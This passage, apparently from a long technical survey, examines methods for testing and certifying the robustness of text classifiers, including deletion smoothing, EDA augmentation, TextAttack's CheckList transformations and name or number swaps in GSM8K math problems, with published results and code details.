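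They first applied the method to malware detection, where the input is a program file and bytes take the place of words. On one dataset, deleting 99.5% of the bytes lowered accuracy from 98.9% to 96.5% and gave a median radius of 137 bytes, one below the maximum. For 91% of the test files, the label was both correct and guaranteed not to change under any 128 edits. That many edits is small relative to the files, at a median of about 0.06% of the file's length. Still, when they ran a standard set of malware-detection rules on real files, 83% of the matches came from fewer than 128 bytes, so an attacker could evade most such rules with edits of that size.

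A year later, *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) extended the proof from two labels to any number and applied it to text classification with RoBERTa. For each text, it used 1,000 shortened copies to choose the label and 4,000 to bound the vote shares, giving a guarantee that holds with 95% probability.

| Dataset | Average words | Deletion rate | Accuracy without smoothing | Accuracy with smoothing | Median radius (words) |
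|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (news topics) | 38 | 80% | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 231 | 90% | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 |
| Spam-assassin (spam) | 228 | 90% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 |
| LUN (unreliable news) | 270 | 90% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 |
| SatNews (unreliable news) | 385 | 95% | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 |

IMDB and Spam-assassin have texts of almost the same length and used the same deletion rate, yet IMDB lost far more accuracy and had a much smaller radius. Huang and colleagues suggest that sentiment can depend on single words such as "not", while clues to spam or fake news are spread through the text. In the running example, at a 90% deletion rate, "didn't" survives in 10% of copies, and "didn't" and "enjoy", which together decide the label, both survive in only 1%.

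If deleting "didn't" reverses a sentence's sentiment, a certificate with a radius of one guarantees that the classifier is wrong on one of the two versions, because it must give both the same label. Huang and colleagues made the same point in the malware paper with "He likes cat" and "He hates cat". Since a certificate guarantees stability regardless of meaning, it can guarantee overstability on short sentiment texts.

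Smoothing also helped against actual attacks. Under CLARE, accuracy on IMDB was 82.3% with smoothing and 50.3% without, and on AG-News it was 67.9% against 29.5%. These gains probably overstate the benefit, because the smoothed classifier was slow, classifying 100 copies for every query, and Huang and colleagues counted an attack as failed if it ran longer than ten minutes. On SatNews, every CLARE attack on the smoothed classifier timed out. The certified radii don't have this problem, because they don't depend on how long an attacker searches.

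A single deletion rate is a poor compromise for all texts. A rate of 90% leaves about 38 words of an average SatNews article but about one word of the running example, and it deletes every word in 31% of copies of that example. *AdaptDel* (2025) extends the proof to deletion rates that depend on properties of the input, such as its length, and reports a better balance between accuracy and certified radius than with a fixed rate.

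## Synonym replacement, random insertion and random swap in EDA

Besides deleting words, EDA can replace a word with a synonym, insert a word, or swap two words. The edited texts can keep nearly all the evidence for their label and still read very strangely, so if the classifier's answer changes, it is hard to tell whether the new answer is a mistake.

### How the operations work

Wei and Zou reasoned that a long sentence can absorb more changes than a short one without losing its label. For a sentence of *l* words they therefore make

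*n* = α*l*

edits, where α is the share of words to change. (For deletion, α serves as the probability *p*.) Their code drops the fraction but always makes at least one edit, so at α = 0.1 the running example gets one.

- **Synonym replacement** picks *n* random words that are not stop words and replaces each with a random synonym from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning.
- **Random insertion** picks a random word that is not a stop word, finds a synonym and puts the synonym at a random position. The original word stays. It does this *n* times.
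- **Random swap** picks two random positions and exchanges the words there, *n* times.

| Operation | Wei and Zou's example | Running example, one edit |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A sad, superior human comedy played out on the back roads of life | I didn't enjoy the 3 films Anna showed us in Paris |
| Synonym replacement | "sad" becomes "lamentable", "back roads" becomes "backward road" | I didn't enjoy the 3 **pictures** Anna showed us in Paris |
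| Random insertion | … played out on **funniness** the back roads of life | I didn't enjoy the 3 films **movie** Anna showed us in Paris |
| Random swap | … played out on **roads** back **the** of life | I didn't enjoy the 3 **us** Anna showed **films** in Paris |

Each swap moves two words, so at the same α random swap affects up to twice as many words as synonym replacement. The two words can be anywhere in the text, which gives 55 possible swaps in the running example. nlpaug, another augmentation library, swaps only neighbouring words, which is a much milder edit.

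### Why WordNet synonyms go wrong

WordNet has a separate entry for each sense of a word, and EDA's code collects synonyms from all of them without checking which sense or part of speech the sentence uses. This is how "back roads" became "backward road". "Back" is an adjective in that phrase, but "backward" is a synonym of the adverb, as in "step back". "Roads" became singular because WordNet lists words in their base form.

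Synonym replacement causes worse problems in the running example. WordNet has no entry for the pronoun "us", but it lists "US" as a name for the United States. Because the lookup ignores capitals and "us" is not on the stop-word list, EDA can change the films that Anna "showed us" to films that she "showed America". It can also replace "films" with "shoot", a synonym of the verb "to film", and "showed" with "prove" or "usher". *Random Text Perturbations Work, but not Always* (Wang, 2022) gives an example in which EDA, with two edits per copy, turned Wei and Zou's "human comedy" into "homo funniness".

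TextAttack makes its synonym edits with the module *Word Swap by swapping synonyms in WordNet*, which searches all of a word's senses, as Wei and Zou's original code does. The module drops synonyms of more than one word, whereas Wei and Zou's code can replace "Paris" with "french capital". It also changes one occurrence of a word at a time, whereas theirs changes every occurrence. Wei and Zou's code picks the word first and then a synonym, so it doesn't share TextAttack's bias towards words with many substitutes. Those words tend to have many senses, and a random synonym is most likely to be wrong for such words.

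A part-of-speech check rules out some bad synonyms. *How Effective is Task-Agnostic Data Augmentation for Pretrained Transformers?* (Longpre, Wang and DuBois, 2020) adds one to EDA so that "back" in "to back the government" cannot become "rear". TextFlint, a library of robustness tests, also takes part of speech into account. In the running example, the check would reject "shoot" as a replacement for "films" but still allow "prove" for "showed", since both are verbs.

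### What a changed answer can reveal

Synonym replacement tests whether the classifier depends on particular wording. If replacing "films" with "pictures" changes the prediction, the classifier has learned something about the word "films" that has nothing to do with sentiment. A change after replacing "films" with "shoot" is harder to interpret, since the prediction may have changed only because the sentence now makes little sense. It is still an error if the rest of the sentence settles the label, as it does here, but it is weak evidence of how the classifier handles real paraphrases.

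Random insertion tests whether a stray word can distract the classifier. "Love" is one of WordNet's synonyms for "enjoy", so a copy might read "I didn't enjoy the 3 films love Anna showed us in Paris". The correct label is still negative, and a classifier that switches to positive is probably counting positive words. The test is fairly gentle because the inserted word is always a synonym of something already in the text, so in a sentence without negation it usually supports the same label as the rest. Insertion would never produce anything like the misleading sentence about Jeff Dean that Jia and Liang added to their paragraphs.

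On sentiment data, failures from insertion and swaps are also easier to attribute to the classifier than failures from synonym replacement or deletion. Wang observes that a few keywords often carry the sentiment of a sentence. Synonym replacement and deletion can remove a keyword, but insertion and swaps keep every original word. Swaps can still change the sentiment, mainly by moving a word into or out of the scope of a negation. For example, swapping "cheap" and "dirty" in "The hotel was cheap, not dirty" reverses the sentiment.

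Random swap tests only whether a classifier is too sensitive to word order. It can catch one that changes its answer when "Anna" and "us" are swapped, but a classifier that ignores word order gets a perfect score.

Such classifiers exist, and held-out accuracy may not expose them. Wang trained several small networks to decide whether two questions have the same meaning, using one Chinese and one English dataset. The simplest, CBOW (continuous bag of words), adds up the embeddings of the words in each question, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. "Did Anna call Ben" and "Did Ben call Anna" are the same input to it. Trained on the full datasets, it did about as well as networks that can use word order:

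| Network | Can use word order? | Chinese questions | English questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBOW | No | 73.8% | 77.7% |
| CNN (convolutional) | Yes, within short spans | 72.9% | 75.9% |
| LSTM (recurrent) | Yes | 74.8% | 77.9% |

The result shows that a network can do well on a dataset with very little information about word order. It does not show that larger models ignore word order, because these networks were trained from scratch. Testing whether a classifier has learned word order requires reorderings that *should* change the label, like the hotel example, and random swap produces those only by accident.

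### What the released code does to the text first

The program in Wei and Zou's repository, *eda nlp*, makes nine copies per text by default, with α at 10% for all four operations. Before making any copies, it converts the text to lower case, deletes apostrophes and replaces every remaining character outside a–z with a space. This cleaning alone turns the running example into "i didnt enjoy the films anna showed us in paris". It removes the number and gives the negation a spelling that the classifier may rarely have seen.

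The text cleaning in EDA's code can do more damage than the operations themselves. "We're" becomes "were" and "I'll" becomes "ill". A review that says "2/10, avoid" loses its score, and the code crashes on text with no letters, such as "10/10". A failure rate measured with this code therefore combines the effects of the cleaning and the operations. The cleaning made no difference in Wei and Zou's experiments because they had already cleaned the data in nearly the same way, leaving phrases like "oscar wilde is classic satire" where the original presumably had "Oscar Wilde's".

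The EDA program returns the cleaned original as the last item in its output. A tester can compare the classifier's predictions on the edited copies with its prediction on this cleaned text instead of the raw text. A tester who counts the last item as an edited copy will get the wrong failure rate.

The code also differs from the paper in two ways. First, it can insert synonyms of stop words, which the paper rules out. WordNet lists "in" as an abbreviation of "inch" and as the symbol for indium, so the code can insert "inch" or "indium" into the running example. Second, in the paper, EDA picks one operation at random for each copy, while the code makes copies with all four operations, shuffles them and keeps as many as the user asked for. With the default of nine, it makes three copies per operation and discards three of the twelve at random. If a user asks for four copies, it makes eight,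 and there is a 21% chance that none of the four it keeps comes from random swap.

TextAttack follows a similar plan. It runs the four operations separately, merges the results, removes duplicates and returns four copies by default, normally one per operation. If a user asks for seven copies, it still makes only one per operation and returns at most four. It omits the original's cleaning. Its stop-word rule applies to synonym replacement but should have no effect on insertion, swap or deletion.

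TextAttack's EDA pools the copies from its four operations without recording which operation made each one. A classifier that fails on 10% of the pooled copies may fail on 10% from each operation, or on 34% of the deletions and 2% of everything else. Running the four augmenters separately gives a failure rate for each operation.

### EDA's results as a training method

Wei and Zou tested EDA on five classification tasks: film reviews, product reviews, subjective versus objective sentences, question types, and pros versus cons. They trained a recurrent and a convolutional network on 500, 2,000, 5,000 or all examples, with and without edited copies of those examples. Averaged over the tasks and both networks, EDA raised accuracy by 3.0 percentage points with 500 examples and by 0.8 points with the full data. Training with EDA on half of the data matched the accuracy of training without EDA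 on all of it.

The EDA paper also tested each operation alone, with α from 0.05 to 0.5. All four helped at low α. Deletion gave the largest gains there but severely hurt performance at high α, when up to half of the words were missing. Synonym replacement also hurt performance at high α. The gains from random swap shrank once α reached 0.3, where the swaps nearly shuffle the sentence. Insertion was the most stable, possibly because it keeps all the original words in their original order. The best setting overall was about 0.1, which became the default.

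Wei and Zou offer one piece of evidence that the edited copies keep their labels. They trained a recurrent network on the pros-and-cons data without EDA, then fed it test sentences along with nine edited copies of each. They used t-SNE to plot the high-dimensional outputs of the network's last layer in two dimensions. The copies landed close to their originals, and Wei and Zou concluded that most had kept their labels.

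Wei and Zou's plot is weak evidence that the edited copies keep their labels, because it relies on a classifier and nobody read the copies for this test. A network that ignores "didn't" would place "I didn't enjoy the films" right next to "I enjoy the films", even though the two sentences have opposite labels. The code for the plot also makes its nine copies at strengths rising from 10% to 90%. A sentence with 90% of its words deleted has usually lost its meaning, so if its point stays close to the original, the more likely explanation is that the network is overstable.

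Using EDA for both training and testing also makes classifiers harder to compare. Training on copies with swapped words and unchanged labels makes a network less sensitive to word order, which raises its score on a random-swap test. A classifier trained with EDA should therefore do better on an EDA test than an otherwise identical classifier, even if it is no better at the task. A fair comparison has to account for which classifiers were trained on such copies.

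Later experiments did not always reproduce the gains. Karimi, Rossi and Prati (2021), in *AEDA*, reran EDA with Wei and Zou's code on the same five tasks and compared it with a simpler edit of their own, AEDA ("an easier data augmentation"). AEDA keeps every word in its original order and only inserts punctuation. It picks a number between 1 and a third of the sentence length and inserts that many marks at random positions, choosing from the full stop, comma, semicolon, colon, question mark and exclamation mark.

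| Training examples | EDA, Wei and Zou | EDA, Karimi and colleagues | AEDA, Karimi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | +3.0 | +1.8 | +3.2 |
| 2,000 | +0.8 | −1.4 | +1.0 |
| 5,000 | +0.9 | −1.6 | +0.4 |
| All | +0.8 | −1.6 | +0.5 |

The figures are changes in average accuracy, in percentage points. Karimi and colleagues suspected that their different training/test split explained part of the gap, but the number of copies may matter more. Karimi and colleagues added 16 copies per sentence at every dataset size, while Wei and Zou recommended 16 only for sets of about 500 sentences and four for sets of 5,000 or more. With 16 altered copies for each original sentence, errors in the copies could easily outweigh the benefit of variety. With nine copies, EDA did better in the rerun on small datasets.

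### Pretrained models gain little

Wei and Zou's networks started with pretrained word embeddings but learned everything else from the training set. BERT and its successors are pretrained on huge amounts of text, and Wei and Zou expected EDA to help such models very little.

Longpre and colleagues tested this on BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, a pretrained model that learns by predicting words in varying orders. They used six datasets and between 500 and about 8,000 training examples. They compared EDA and back-translation, which translates a sentence into German and back to get a paraphrase, with no augmentation. For each setting they tried 30 combinations of training options, ran the best one 20 times and kept the ten runs with the highest validation scores. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

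| Model | 500 examples | 2,000 examples | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (from Wei and Zou) | +3.8 | +0.7 | +0.9 |
| CNN (from Wei and Zou) | +2.1 | +0.8 | +0.5 |
| BERT | +1.13 | +0.82 | +0.61 |
| XLNet | +0.56 | +0.22 | −0.01 |
| RoBERTa | −0.14 | +0.02 | +0.03 |

The results for the three pretrained models overstate the benefit of augmentation, because they use the better result from EDA or back-translation, which gave augmentation twice as many tuning attempts. BERT's gain also comes largely from MNLI. Without that dataset, its average gain falls well below one point at every size. Longpre and colleagues suggest that MNLI is either unusually hard to learn from few examples or full of words that give away the label, such as "not", which the edits may spread more evenly across the labels.

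Longpre and colleagues suggest that augmentation helped little overall because pretraining already supplies the variety that edited copies are meant to add. BERT, which had the least pretraining of the three models, gained the most. They also looked at film reviews that an LSTM could classify only with augmentation but RoBERTa could classify without it. A set of 100 such reviews contained 206 rare words found nowhere else in the data, compared with an average of 116 for 100 random reviews. Longpre and colleagues used Wei and Zou's released code, so unless they changed its cleaning step, their EDA copies also lacked capitals, digits and punctuation. This could have made EDA less effective with RoBERTa and XLNet, which distinguish capitals from lower case, but it can't explain why back-translation did little better.

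Karimi and colleagues got a similar result for EDA with BERT. With one edited copy per sentence, accuracy fell from 91.10% to 90.99% on SST-2 and from 97.00% to 96.00% on TREC, a question-type dataset. AEDA reached 91.76% on SST-2 and 97.20% on TREC. TREC has only 500 test questions, so AEDA's gain there is one question and EDA's loss is five.

### When small changes in meaning matter

All of Wei and Zou's tasks assign one label to one text, and most of their labels stay correct after a clumsy edit. Such edits more easily make labels wrong in question matching. For example, if an edit changes "films" to "shoot" in one of two matching questions, the pair may no longer match, but augmentation keeps the label "match".

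Wang chose this task for that reason and wrote REDA ("revised EDA") to run the test. REDA leaves out the cleaning step, never returns duplicates, replaces one occurrence of a word at a time and adds a fifth operation that mixes the other four. It lowered accuracy when there were few training examples. On the English questions, average accuracy over three networks fell from 65.4% to 63.4% with 10,000 original examples. REDA helped only once there were about 150,000, and the gain with all 260,000 was 0.7 points. On the Chinese questions, it began to help at around 50,000 examples, and the gain on the full set was 2.1 points. EDA became popular for the opposite pattern, since people turn to augmentation when they have little data.

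*Probabilistic Linguistic Knowledge and Token-level Text Augmentation* (Wang, 2023) tested whether the copies' bad grammar might be to blame by adding a filter. REDA produced at least 20 times as many copies as needed, and the filter kept the most natural ones according to a simple language model, which scores a text by how common its short word sequences are.

The filter made REDA much better at restoring altered text. When REDA had to restore a Chinese text by choosing between the original word and three unrelated ones, it succeeded 22% of the time without the filter, about what chance would give, and 88% with it. It undid a single random swap 9% of the time without the filter and 69% with it. But across both languages, Wang found no significant difference between networks trained with the more natural, filtered copies and those trained with unfiltered ones.

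Wang also trained ERNIE-Gram, a pretrained model, on the Chinese questions. Its accuracy fell with REDA at every training set size, from 78.7% to 77.5% with 5,000 examples and from 87.4% to 85.7% with the full set. The filter made almost no difference for this model either. Wang's explanation is that few of the copies, filtered or not, were true paraphrases. A copy can read smoothly and still ask a different question, so a tester who discards only the ungrammatical copies will keep some whose correct label has changed.

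## Names, places, numbers and contractions in CheckList

CheckList avoids most of EDA's trouble with synonyms because its edits change only a few kinds of words. In the running example, a tester could replace "Anna", "Paris" or "3", or write out "didn't" as "did not", and the sentence would still be negative. If the classifier's answer changes, the classifier is almost certainly at fault.

TextAttack took these edits from the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, which is much broader.

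### A grid of skills and tests

With CheckList, testers look only at a classifier's inputs and outputs, so they can test a commercial service without seeing its code or training data. They begin by drawing a grid. Each row is a language skill that the task may need. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest ten: vocabulary, synonyms and antonyms, robustness to typos, named entities (people, places and so on), fairness, the order of events, negation, coreference (whom "he" or "she" refers to), who did what to whom, and logic. Each column is one of three kinds of test:

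| Kind of test | What should happen | Example | Google's failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality test (MFT) | The classifier gives a simple sentence its known label | "I didn't love the food" is negative | 76.4% |
| Invariance test (INV) | The prediction stays the same after an edit | "San Jose" becomes "Denver" in a tweet | 20.8% |
| Directional expectation test (DIR) | The prediction does not move the wrong way after an edit | Adding "You are lame." does not make a tweet more positive | 34.6% |

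The failure rates are for Google's commercial sentiment service on tests of negation, named entities and vocabulary, respectively. Some cells of the grid are empty because not every skill suits every kind of test.

A minimum functionality test is a small check of one behaviour, like a unit test in programming. Testers can write the sentences by hand or generate them from a template such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}". With three negations, four verbs and five things, this template gives 60 sentences. The CheckList software also uses RoBERTa to suggest words for a blank. For "I really ___ the flight", the suggestions include "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret", so a person has to sort them before use.

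An invariance test has a stricter definition of failure than the simple change of label used so far. The label must change and the probability must also move by more than 0.1:

*f*(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*) and |*P*(*x*′) − *P*(*x*)| > 0.1.

The BERT and RoBERTa classifiers were trained only on positive and negative labels, so Ribeiro and colleagues counted a probability of positive sentiment between ⅓ and ⅔ as neutral. If an edit lowers that probability from 0.68 to 0.64, the label changes from positive to neutral, but the test still passes because the change is within the allowed margin. A drop from 0.75 to 0.55 fails. The margin excludes label changes in texts that were already close to the boundary between two labels, so a CheckList failure rate cannot be higher than the plain flip rate on the same edits.

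### How often names and places changed the prediction

Ribeiro and colleagues tested three commercial sentiment services in November 2019, along with BERT and RoBERTa models trained on the film reviews in SST-2. The table shows the failure rates for four invariance tests on airline tweets.

| Edit | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a location | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 7.6% | 6.4% |
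| Change a person's name | 2.4% | 15.1% | 9.1% | 6.6% | 2.4% |
| Swap two neighbouring letters | 5.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% | 5.2% | 3.8% |
| Add a random link or Twitter handle | 9.6% | 13.4% | 24.8% | 11.4% | 7.4% |

Google's service changed its prediction twice as often when a place name was replaced as when a typo was added, even though only the typo damages a word. One failure came from changing "San Jose" to "Denver" in a tweet about missing the "nerdbird". Ribeiro and colleagues repeated the tests in April 2020 and got similar results.

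A single random swap would probably cause a failure less often than the table suggests. The software released with *CheckList* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) groups each text with several edited copies, and by default the whole group fails if one copy fails. The percentages therefore probably count tweets for which at least one of several replacements caused a failure.

An average over random names can also hide a pattern in which names cause errors. Ribeiro and colleagues gave a BERT reading comprehension model short texts such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who the doctor was. The model wrongly picked the man 89.1% of the time when the doctor was a woman, and wrongly picked the woman 3.2% of the time when the doctor was a man. With "secretary" the bias reversed, and the model wrongly picked the woman 60.5% of the time and the man 4.0%. Averaging all four cases would give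 a moderate failure rate and hide the stereotype.

### The same edit in two tasks

A name swap that is harmless in sentiment analysis can change the right answer in question matching, as with "England" and "Turkey" earlier. Replacing "Hillary Clinton" with "Nicole Perez" in both questions is an invariance test, but replacing the name in only one should make the answer "no match". Ribeiro and colleagues ran both versions:

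| Edit | Right behaviour | BERT fails | RoBERTa fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the name in both questions | Keep the answer | 11.8% | 9.4% |
| Change the name in one question | Answer "no match" | 35.1% | 30.1% |

The same models were oversensitive to names in the first test and overstable in the second. Overstability, which invariance tests miss, was about three times as common.

TextAttack's CheckList augmenter can change the correct label of a question pair when the tester expects it to stay the same. By default it changes one occurrence of a name at a time, so a name that appeared in both questions will no longer match. If the tester keeps the original label, a classifier that correctly predicts "no match" fails the test. The name and location transformations have a `consistent` option that replaces every occurrence with the same value, but the CheckList augmenter leaves it off, so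 testers who need it have to build their own augmenter.

### TextAttack's five transformations

TextAttack combines five transformations under the name CheckList:

| Transformation | How it works | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Change number | Replaces a number with a random one of similar size | I didn't enjoy the **5** films … |
| Change location | Replaces a country with a country or a city with a city | … showed us in **Denver** |
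| Change name | Replaces a name with one from a list | … films **Maria** showed us … |
| Expand | Writes out a contraction | I **did not** enjoy … |
| Contract | Shortens a pair of words such as "did not" | Nothing to contract |

The augmenter prepares three candidate replacements each for the number, the place and the name, but only one for the contraction. It picks among these candidates at random, so only about one copy in ten changes the contraction. Testers interested in contractions should run that transformation separately.

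TextAttack's *Word Swap by Changing Number* replaces a number *n* with a whole number between 1 and 2*n*. The 3 in the running example can become any whole number from 1 to 6, so it can stay 3 or produce the ungrammatical "1 films". The year 2019 can become 873 or 3512. The code never changes 0, 2 or 4, perhaps because people write "2" and "4" for "to" and "for" in tweets. It also treats "one" as a number and can only replace it with "two", so "one of the best films" becomes "two of the best films".

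TextAttack finds names and places with a tagger, a separate model that marks which words refer to people, places or organizations. It changes a word only if the tagger's confidence is about 70% or higher. According to TextAttack's *Word Swap by Changing Location*, a place must also appear in a list of countries, nationalities or cities, so rivers and mountain ranges usually stay unchanged. Before the look-up, the code capitalizes the first letter of each word and lowercases the rest. This turns "USA" into "Usa", which is unlikely to be on the list.

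TextAttack's name transformation draws a new surname only when the surname follows a first name. It treats a name that stands alone as a first name, which is a problem for film reviews, where "Hitchcock's best film" can become "Kevin's best film". It also draws all first names from one list, so it can turn "Anna lost her phone" into "David lost her phone". In the examples for the original CheckList software, by contrast, "John" becomes "Ian" or "Robert" and "Mary" becomes "Katherine" or "Alexandra". Neither TextAttack edit changes the sentiment, but the odd sentence, rather than the new name, may change a classifier's prediction.

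Expansion and contraction use a fixed list of about 80 pairs, and TextAttack's list is case-sensitive. It contains "it is" but not "It is", so the code cannot contract those words at the start of a sentence. A contraction typed with a curly apostrophe won't match either. Some expansions are wrong because the list has only one expansion for each contraction. For example, "it's been a great trip" becomes "it is been a great trip".

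In TextAttack, after one edit, the code also can no longer contract anything to the right of the changed word. It checks that the words it may edit are numbered without gaps from the start of the text, and the rule against editing a word twice removes each changed word from that sequence. Both the rule and this limit matter only for texts of at least 20 words.

The CheckList attack uses the same five transformations. According to a comment in TextAttack's code, it needs the rule against repeated edits because the search could otherwise expand "didn't" and contract "did not" forever. The attack counts any wrong label as a success, without CheckList's margin of 0.1, so its success rate is not comparable with the percentages that Ribeiro and colleagues reported.

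### Texts with nothing to change

"The plot was dull and the acting was worse" contains no name, place, number or contraction. The CheckList augmenter returns it unchanged, so every classifier passes. The overall failure rate therefore depends on coverage:

failure rate over all texts = coverage × failure rate over changed texts.

Differences in coverage, the share of texts that CheckList changes, make results from different datasets hard to compare. If a classifier fails on 10% of the changed texts in each dataset, its overall failure rate is 9% on news stories with 90% coverage but 0.5% on short product comments with 5% coverage. Low coverage is also a likely reason CheckList had almost no effect on image captions in a comparison of the four methods.

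In the original CheckList software, an edit function returns nothing if it finds nothing to change, and the software leaves that text out of the test. The 20.8% for Google is therefore a rate among tweets that contained a location. TextAttack would give a lower figure for the same edits on the same tweets, unless the tester removed the unchanged copies first.

How many sentences the augmenter can edit depends on their formatting as well as their content. The sentences in SST-2 are in lower case, which makes names harder for a tagger to find, and they split contractions, as in "it 's", a form the expansion list doesn't include. A tester could easily get close to zero failures on SST-2 because the augmenter found almost nothing to edit.

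In long texts, CheckList may also change fewer words than it should. At the default setting of 10%, a 40-word review should have four changed words. If it contains one name and nothing else that CheckList can edit, the augmenter changes only that name, which is 2.5% of the words.

### What the augmenter leaves out

The worst failures that Ribeiro and colleagues found did not come from edits at all. They came from sentences that the testers generated from templates:

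| Test sentence | Right label | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | Positive or neutral | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% | 84.8% | 7.2% |
| "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | Negative | 98.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 74.0% | 30.2% |
| "Do I think the pilot was fantastic? No." | Negative | 96.8% | 90.8% | 81.6% | 55.4% | 54.8% |

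The percentages are failure rates over all sentences of each type. TextAttack's augmenter has no templates, so it can test these constructions only if they already occur in the tester's data. Even then it would probably miss the error. If it expands "wasn't" to "was not" in the first sentence and the classifier labels both versions negative, the classifier passes the invariance test even though both labels are wrong.

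The original CheckList software also includes edits that TextAttack's CheckList recipe omits, such as adding typos or negating a sentence. Negation turns "John is a man" into "John is not a man", which lets testers check for overstability.

The evidence that CheckList helps people find bugs is also mainly about the parts missing from the augmenter. Ribeiro and colleagues asked 18 people with experience in language processing to test a BERT question-matching model for two hours. One group got no guidance, another got the list of skills, and a third got the list plus templates and RoBERTa's suggestions. All three groups wrote only minimum functionality tests.

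| Average per person | No guidance | List of skills | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Sentences or pairs per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Skills tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the increase in bugs found came from the list of skills, which anyone can copy. Templates made the tests far larger but added less than one bug per person, a difference well within the spread of the results. The participants rated the severity of their own bugs, but another rater, who had written no tests, gave almost the same severity totals.

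Ribeiro and colleagues also spent about five hours with the Microsoft team responsible for the company's sentiment service. The team thought of roughly 30 tests, about half of them minimum functionality tests, and turned about 20 into code. Some covered cases that Ribeiro and colleagues had missed, such as hashtags like "#IHateYou" and the implied complaint in "I wish it was good". The team found many bugs it had not known about, even though the service had already gone through many rounds of testing and customer complaints. The study had no comparison group, and the lead author worked at Microsoft Research.

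### When a new number changes the right answer

Changing numbers is the riskiest of CheckList's edits because the sentiment sometimes depends on them. TextAttack's tutorial uses the sentence "I'd love to go to Japan but the tickets are 500 dollars", and one of the edited copies lowers the price to 75 dollars. The original is a complaint about an expensive flight. In the copy, the price is a bargain and the "but" no longer makes sense.

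Number swaps are worse for ratings. If a review ends with "9 out of 10", the 9 can become any whole number from 1 to 18. About 22% of draws give a score of 4 or less, which contradicts a positive review, and 44% give an impossible score above 10. A tester should exclude ratings from number swaps, or at least inspect the failures that involve them.

For tasks that compare two texts, TextFlint changes numbers to change the label. In its inference example, Mr Zhang has 10 students in one sentence and more than 20 in the other, so the correct label is "contradiction". In its sentence-matching example, people have two hands in one sentence and five in the other, and the label is "no match". TextAttack would make much the same edit but keep the original label.

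Changing a number in an arithmetic problem almost always changes the answer. If Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, he has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. If he picks 30 on Friday instead, the total is 30 + 58 + 60 = 148. A model that still answers 190 is overstable, perhaps because it memorized the original problem. Testers can use the edited problem only if they recompute the answer.

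### Name and number swaps in mathematics problems

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, used templates to recompute the answers. They took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school-level math word problems, and marked the names and numbers that could vary. Each template included conditions, such as divisibility, that kept the answers whole numbers. They made 50 versions of each question and tested 25 language models on the 50 sets of 100 questions.

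For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was on the high side of the 50 new scores. When only the names of people, places, foods and currencies changed, the original score was close to the middle of the new ones. Changing only the numbers lowered the scores and made them vary more. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some original questions had leaked into the training data, and hypothesized that the models were imitating reasoning steps they had seen instead of reasoning logically.

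The gaps between sets show that the models were inconsistent, but they don't show that some sets were harder than others. Gemma2-9B's best score was more than 12 points above its worst, and Phi-3.5-mini's gap was about 15 points. A model with an independent 80% chance of solving each question would have a standard deviation of 4 points on sets of 100, and its best and worst scores over 50 sets would typically differ by about 18 points. The lower average on the new questions is the stronger result.

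Two years later, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, checked that average on 20 of the same models. The 50 versions of a question are not independent, since an easy question tends to stay easy, so they fitted a model that gives each question its own difficulty:

log-odds of a correct answer = *a* + *b* × *V* + *u*,

where *V* is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original, *u* is the difficulty of the question's template and *b* measures the effect of the swaps. They refitted it on 2,000 random resamples of the 100 templates to see how stable *b* was. Only 8 of the 20 models had a statistically significant effect.

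Długosz and colleagues also found that the new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported no significant increase in range. Larger numbers make the arithmetic harder without changing the reasoning. To account for this, Długosz and colleagues added up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each question. The kiwi problem scores log 44 + log 58 ≈ 3.4, and the same problem with 440 and 580 would score about 5.4. Once they included this sum in the statistical model, the swaps no longer had a significant effect on four of the eight models.

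The remaining models had different problems. Phi-2's deficit disappeared when the prompt asked for Python code, so the cause was probably weak arithmetic. Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B were the only models for which Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except patterns learned from the training data.

A nonsignificant result doesn't rule out an effect from the swaps, because with only 100 original questions, a drop of a few points is hard to distinguish from chance. Długosz and colleagues tested only models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, none of them recent, and did not separate name swaps from number swaps. Their reanalysis undermines the claim that all the models got worse, but it doesn't show whether names are safer to change than numbers.

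It also does not address the largest drop in accuracy that Mirzadeh and colleagues reported, which came from adding an irrelevant detail. In the kiwi problem, the added detail is that five of Sunday's kiwis were smaller than average. Two of the models subtracted those five and answered 185. Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell by more than 65% on problems of this kind.

Researchers disagree about whether number swaps belong in a robustness test. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) requires every meaning-preserving edit to keep the original numbers. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) accepts that new numbers test memorization but objects that they alter the problem's mathematical constraints. *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (2026) changes the numbers, keeps the problem's structure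 and recomputes the answer. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) offers a compromise by changing only the way a number is written, such as "$5" to "5 dollars". Like expanding "didn't", this leaves the answer unchanged.

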